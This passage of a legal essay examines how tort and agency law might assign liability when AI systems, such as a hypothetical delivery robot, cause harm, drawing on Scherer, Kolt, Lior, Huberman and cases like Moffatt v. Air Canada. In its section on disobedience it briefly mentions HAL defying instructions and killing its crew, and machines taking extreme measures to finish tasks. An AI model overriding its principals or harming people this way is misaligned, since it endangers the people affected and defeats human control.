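Scherer also suggested in 2016 that the law could treat AI systems like children. Owners would have responsibilities like those of parents, and would be civilly and perhaps criminally liable if a system caused harm while in their "care".

If this means liability for any harm, it is stricter than the law on actual parents. In the United States, parents are generally not liable for a child's wrong just because they are the parents. They are liable for their own carelessness, for example if they know their son throws stones at cars and leave him alone beside a busy road. Nearly every state also has a statute that makes parents pay for some of the harm their children do, but these laws mostly cover deliberate acts and limit the amount. California's applies to wilful misconduct, with a basic limit of $25,000 that the state adjusts for inflation.

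Under the ordinary parental rule, the passer-by gets nothing, because the firm supervised its robot with reasonable care. A statute like California's would not help either, since the robot did not knock anyone down on purpose. Even if a court applied the statute anyway, a $25,000 limit would leave $175,000 unpaid. Only Scherer's stricter version would make the firm pay in full, and it has little support in the law of parents and children.

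The passer-by would also be worse off than someone injured by a child, because nobody can sue the robot. A child is a legal person, so the victim can sue the child as well as the parents. Courts compare the child's conduct with what they would expect of a reasonable child of the same age. Few children can pay $200,000, but the family's home insurance may cover the claim.

The comparison with parents works better for supervision. The firm can read a record of everything the robot did, limit its speed and restore last week's software, so a court might expect closer supervision from a robot's operator than from a parent. But Krook points out that having a human review each of an AI agent's decisions would make the technology very slow, and that human supervisors tend to become dependent on the systems they are supposed to check. The firm could perhaps have required approval for any manoeuvre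 the robot had never tried. If that was cheap and practical, leaving it out might have been negligent, but then the firm would not have been as careful as the example assumes.

### Rights that grow with maturity

Scherer's more original suggestion was that a new kind of AI system might start with very limited rights and gain more as it "matured", as long as it was not "naughty". This is attractive because the system would gain freedom only by behaving well.

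Children mature in broadly similar ways and at similar ages, so the law can make most of them adults at 18, but software has no such timetable. A year of safe deliveries in a quiet suburb shows little about how a robot will behave in a crowded city centre, and an update may replace the program that made those deliveries. It is also unclear whether a new copy of a mature system should count as mature too.

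The shift in responsibility is a more serious problem. Parents can gradually stop answering for a child because the child takes over that responsibility and eventually earns money to pay for any harm. If the firm's responsibility faded as its robot matured, the victim would have to rely on whatever assets the robot had, such as the $10,000 in the earlier example. Because of its clean record, the delivery robot is the kind of system that would have been given more independence shortly before the accident.

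The idea would work better as a form of licensing. Many places restrict new drivers, for instance by banning late-night driving, and lift the restrictions as they gain experience. A regulator could do the same with delivery robots, starting them on quiet streets at low speed and letting them into busier areas as their record improved. This wouldn't require giving the robot rights, and the firm's liability could stay the same throughout.

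## Liability for employees and for legal agents

If the law treated the delivery robot like an employee, the firm that runs it might be vicariously liable for the accident, as a pizzeria is for its driver's bad driving. Scherer's article develops this comparison using agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

### The employer's fault and the employee's

Suppose a pizzeria hires a driver without checking his record, and he has three convictions for drunk driving. If he crashes drunk on a delivery, the pizzeria is liable for its own negligence in hiring him. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) calls negligent supervision a form of primary liability, because the fault is the principal's own. Under respondeat superior, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it hired and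 supervised them carefully.

A principal can also be liable for what it authorised a legal agent to do. A legal agent acts on the principal's behalf and under its control, but does not have to be an employee. For example, a landowner who sends a contractor to fell trees that turn out to belong to a neighbour has to pay the neighbour for them, because the contractor did what the landowner asked.

In 2016 Scherer stressed the employer's own negligence. On that basis, a firm that bought a robot with a bad safety record, or ignored reports of near misses, would be liable for the injuries that followed. But the delivery firm took reasonable care, so the passer-by with the $200,000 loss would still get nothing.

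In the 2018 article, Scherer goes further, writing that an AI system's lack of personhood "would present no barrier" to treating it as the agent of whoever created or deployed it (quoted in Lior). Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes another passage, in which Scherer points out that agency law already expects agents to have intelligence and discretion, and sometimes to act against their principal's instructions. Unpredictability makes learning systems awkward for negligence law, but employers have never been able to predict everything their employees do.

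Every step of the argument for the model is open to dispute. The argument is that an autonomous system acts for a party who controls it and profits from its work, so that party should pay when the system does harm.

### Can a program act for someone?

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. A person can be an individual, an organisation, a government body or anything else with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. The commentary says that a computer program cannot be an agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it.

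Powell (2020), in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, replies that the commentary describes programs "at present" and was written with simpler technology in mind. An automated system performs complex functions in a structured environment, while an autonomous one can also cope with unanticipated events. Powell argues that courts should recognise autonomous systems as persons under agency law, either directly or at least through an LLC that the system controls.

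The technical distinction is real, but it doesn't meet the Restatement's test, because a robot does not acquire rights or duties by coping well with a busy street. Dogs also cope with unexpected events, and the Restatement still treats animals as instruments. Powell's direct route would also conflict with the bans on AI personhood in Idaho and Utah.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, proposes a smaller change. Autonomous machines would be legal agents without being legal persons, so the party that deployed them could be liable for their conduct, but the machines never could. Human agents have to consent to the relationship and owe their principal loyalty because they have interests of their own. Huberman argues that machines have no interests, so these requirements would serve no purpose. Lior makes a similar point about loyalty, and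 thinks a machine is more likely to be too loyal, taking extreme measures to finish its task.

*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argues that bots are tools because they cannot consent, and that the company that deploys them would be bound by what they do whether they are tools or agents. This is persuasive for contracts, such as a sale made to a customer through a shop's software. But the label matters a great deal for accidents, because the owner of a tool generally pays only if the owner was careless or the tool was defective, whereas an employer can be liable without being at fault.

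Courts have held employers liable even when the victim could not sue the employee. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man driving for his employer negligently injured his own wife. The law at the time did not let her sue her husband, but New York's highest court allowed her to sue the employer. The passer-by's inability to sue the robot therefore does not by itself rule out this kind of liability. But the case differs from the robot's because the husband breached a duty to drive carefully, and a robot has no legal duties.

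Huberman's proposal seems better than Powell's, because it gives the passer-by someone to sue without giving the robot any rights. A judge who adopted it would have to depart from the Restatement, which judges may do because a restatement is not itself law.

### Control and profit

An employer's control has always meant the right to direct the work, which doesn't require steering every movement. A hospital can be liable for a surgeon it employs even if none of its managers could perform the operation. The delivery firm has the right to direct its robot's work, since it chooses the robot's routes and hours and can switch it off. The firm lacked full control when the robot knocked someone down, but that does not defeat the second step of the argument.

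Courts also have to distinguish employees from independent contractors, because a business is usually not liable for a contractor's wrongs. They ask who provides the equipment, who bears the financial risk and who has a chance to profit. The robot resembles an employee on all these points, because it owns nothing and cannot earn anything for itself.

Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that this reasoning could backfire. If a principal's liability depends on how much control it exercises, companies could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. A court could prevent this by looking at the control a company was entitled to exercise, whether or not it did so.

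Profit is a weaker basis for liability than it looks, because an employer can be liable without making any. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a non-profit organisation liable for an employee's sexual abuse of children in its residential care, because its work had materially increased the risk of abuse. Huberman builds on this idea of risk, which gives the argument a firmer premise: a party that puts a system to work for its own ends should answer for the kinds of wrong that this work makes more likely. The premise would apply equally to a charity that used robots to deliver meals.

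Vicarious liability would also avoid a difficulty that Herbosch (2025) describes in *Liability for AI Agents*. AI systems weaken the direct link between what people intend and what a system does, which makes existing accident law harder to apply. Vicarious liability doesn't require that link. A pizzeria can be liable when its delivery driver runs a red light and injures someone, even though it never intended the driver to do so.

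### What counts as a robot's mistake

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee. Lior overlooks this requirement when she presents respondeat superior as a way to impose strict liability for AI accidents. The employer's liability is strict only in that the employer itself need not have been careless.

Huberman would judge a machine's outward behaviour by the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. This fits negligence law, which already judges conduct rather than character. A court deciding whether a driver was going too fast does not need to know whether the driver cared about other people. The approach works less well for fraud, which depends on what the wrongdoer knew or believed.

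Whether the passer-by is compensated now depends on how the robot moved. If it cut across a crowded pavement without slowing down, which a careful human courier would not have done, the firm would owe the full $200,000 even though the firm itself took care. If the robot swerved to avoid a fallen cyclist, and a careful courier would have done the same, there was no wrong and the passer-by gets nothing. Under the wild-animal rule, the firm would probably have to pay in both cases.

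A human standard can also be too lenient. A robot may brake much faster than a person, and it would be odd to excuse a collision that any working robot would have avoided. Kolt looks to a Restatement rule under which agents must show the care and skill normal for similar agents, including any special skills they have. He worries that this would hold specialised systems to a higher standard than general-purpose ones, and so discourage the best-resourced developers from building specialised systems. The rule also concerns what an agent owes its principal, so courts would need to adapt it for injured strangers.

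Comparing robots only with other robots has a different weakness, because a dangerous behavior shared by every robot on the market would count as normal. A court could deal with both problems by treating a careful human's conduct as the minimum and expecting more where robots can reliably do better.

A court could also avoid saying that a robot broke a duty by using the Restatement's rule on authorised conduct. This makes a principal liable for conduct it authorised if that conduct would have been a wrong had the principal done it personally. The court could ask whether the firm's manager, pushing the parcels in a cart, would have been negligent to move as the robot did. The manager certainly has a duty to take care. The firm would reply that it authorised deliveries and not this manoeuvre, so the passer-by would rather rely on respondeat superior, which covers unauthorised ways of doing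 authorised work.

### When a system disobeys

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, uses the example of HAL, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He explores the argument that HAL stopped being anybody's agent at some point before the killings, because it had defied its principal's instructions. If that is right, the employee model fails in the cases people worry about most.

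An employer is liable for harm an employee causes on a detour, such as a courier's stop for coffee between deliveries, but not on a "frolic", such as taking the van to the seaside for the weekend. Disobeying the employer does not by itself make a trip a frolic. In *Canadian Pacific Railway v. Lockhart* (1942), a railway had forbidden employees to use uninsured cars on its business. A carpenter did so anyway and caused an accident, and the railway was liable because he was still doing its work.

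This supports Scherer's argument that agency law allows for agents who act against their instructions. HAL is a harder case than the carpenter, but it kills people because it believes they threaten the mission it was built to carry out. That is closer to an employee doing his job in a monstrous way than to one taking the van to the seaside for his own purposes.

Lior adds that a human servant has a private life, while an AI system is an agent for as long as it is switched on. Taken literally, this would mean that a machine can never go on a frolic, which seems too broad. If a stranger hacked the delivery robot and used it to smash a shop window, the robot would not be doing the firm's work. Lior accepts that it would be difficult to hold the operator liable for a hack. She suggests treating the designer or manufacturer as the principal if nobody can find the hacker, but the robot isn't working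 for them either. It would be simpler to ask whether they were negligent about security.

Huberman's test is whether the harm is connected to the typical risks of deploying the machine. He takes it from cases like *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship at night, turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, causing the ship to fall against the drydock and damage it. The government was liable, even though nobody could have predicted this particular act and it didn't serve the Coast Guard, because drunken sailors crossing the dock were a normal risk of running a ship. If the sailor had damaged something in the street on his way back, the government would not have been liable. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot that makes an unfamiliar manoeuvre on its round is acting well within its work, because unexpected movement is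 a typical risk of deploying a machine that learns.

Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most autonomous, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's authority. This is a good objection to relying on authority alone, but it is much weaker against respondeat superior, under which the railway had to pay for an act it had expressly forbidden.

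### Who is the principal?

Scherer asked in June 2016 how the law should divide responsibility between a system and the parties that own, operate and supervise it, and the article returns to that problem. Kolt calls its analysis of how to allocate liability "incisive". He cites it when discussing each party's ability to alter a system's design or operation, alongside an EU rule for companies that substantially modify certain AI systems. Kolt does not say how Scherer divides liability, but the context suggests that the division depends partly on who could change the system. He also lists Scherer among the scholars interested in holding AI agents themselves accountable under some conditions, though this would compensate the passer-by only if the robot had money.

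Lior describes two ways a court could identify the principal. It could look for whoever sent the system on the particular task, which is the emphasis of Israel's agency statute, or for whoever was best able to monitor and guide it. She prefers the second because an AI system usually provides a continuing service. Early in a system's development the principal will more often be its designer or manufacturer, and later its owner or operator.

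Scherer applies agency law to a security robot that ran over a small child at a shopping centre. If the centre owned the robot and chose its patrol route, the centre is the principal. If the designer already knew about the malfunction and had failed to update the software, the designer is also a principal. The designer's liability hardly depends on agency law, though, since a designer who ignores a known danger is negligent anyway.

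Lior would make multiple principals jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim could collect the whole amount from any of them. Suppose a court found the delivery firm 70 percent responsible and the developer 30 percent, and the firm was bankrupt. The passer-by could collect all $200,000 from the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the passer-by would get $60,000.

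Lior opposes a statute naming the principal in advance, because control varies so much from case to case. Her position is fair to defendants, but it weakens one of her arguments for the model, that the principal is best placed to buy insurance. A company can't sensibly insure against liability that a court may or may not assign to it after the accident. A better rule might presume that the operator is liable and let it recover from the developer if the software was at fault.

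### Companies and their software in court

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after booking. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal thus relied on the company's own negligence, the ground Scherer had stressed in 2016. If Air Canada had tested the chatbot thoroughly, Moffatt might have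 lost. Under the employee model he would still have won, because the airline would have been liable for a clerk who carelessly gave the same answer.

A court can also apply agency law to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose programs screen job applicants for other companies, claiming that the programs had discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law. Because Workday is a legal person, the judge did not have to decide whether a program can be an agent. The same reasoning might help someone injured by a robot that a delivery firm had hired from a specialist operator, if the operator worked under the firm's control.

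### Proposals for AI agents

Kolt uses agency law mainly to analyse the problems that AI agents create, and does not propose applying it to them directly. He would divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. The first criterion is sensible, and may be close to Scherer's. The second is more doubtful, because courts do not normally make a careful defendant pay more for being rich. The criteria do not by themselves determine when anyone should be liable, so Kolt returns to the Restatement, which covers authorised wrongs and negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. He also questions whether its foreseeability requirement suits systems that are hard to predict.

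Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a complete framework from scratch because nobody can foresee all the complications. It recommends updating agency law step by step, which is close to what Scherer expected courts to do in 2016. This approach would be slow, and the uncertainty would harm the people injured first.

*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper on whether a developer, deployer or user can avoid liability by pointing to the system's autonomy. If Scherer is right about agency law, autonomy is a poor excuse, because principals use agents so that someone else can make decisions for them.

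The number of agents may challenge Scherer's approach more than their independence does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who runs a company with AI agents instead of employees, and notes that it could be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an AI agent can create more agents or delegate work to existing ones. A person cannot supervise even one agent working at machine speed, yet would have to answer for all of them.

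Ordinary agency law can resolve some of these cases, because a principal is generally responsible for a subagent if the original agent had authority to appoint one. If the delivery firm let its scheduling software hire extra robots on busy days, the firm would generally be responsible for those robots. But if nobody had specified whether the software could hire robots, the passer-by's claim might depend on what a program was entitled to infer from its instructions.
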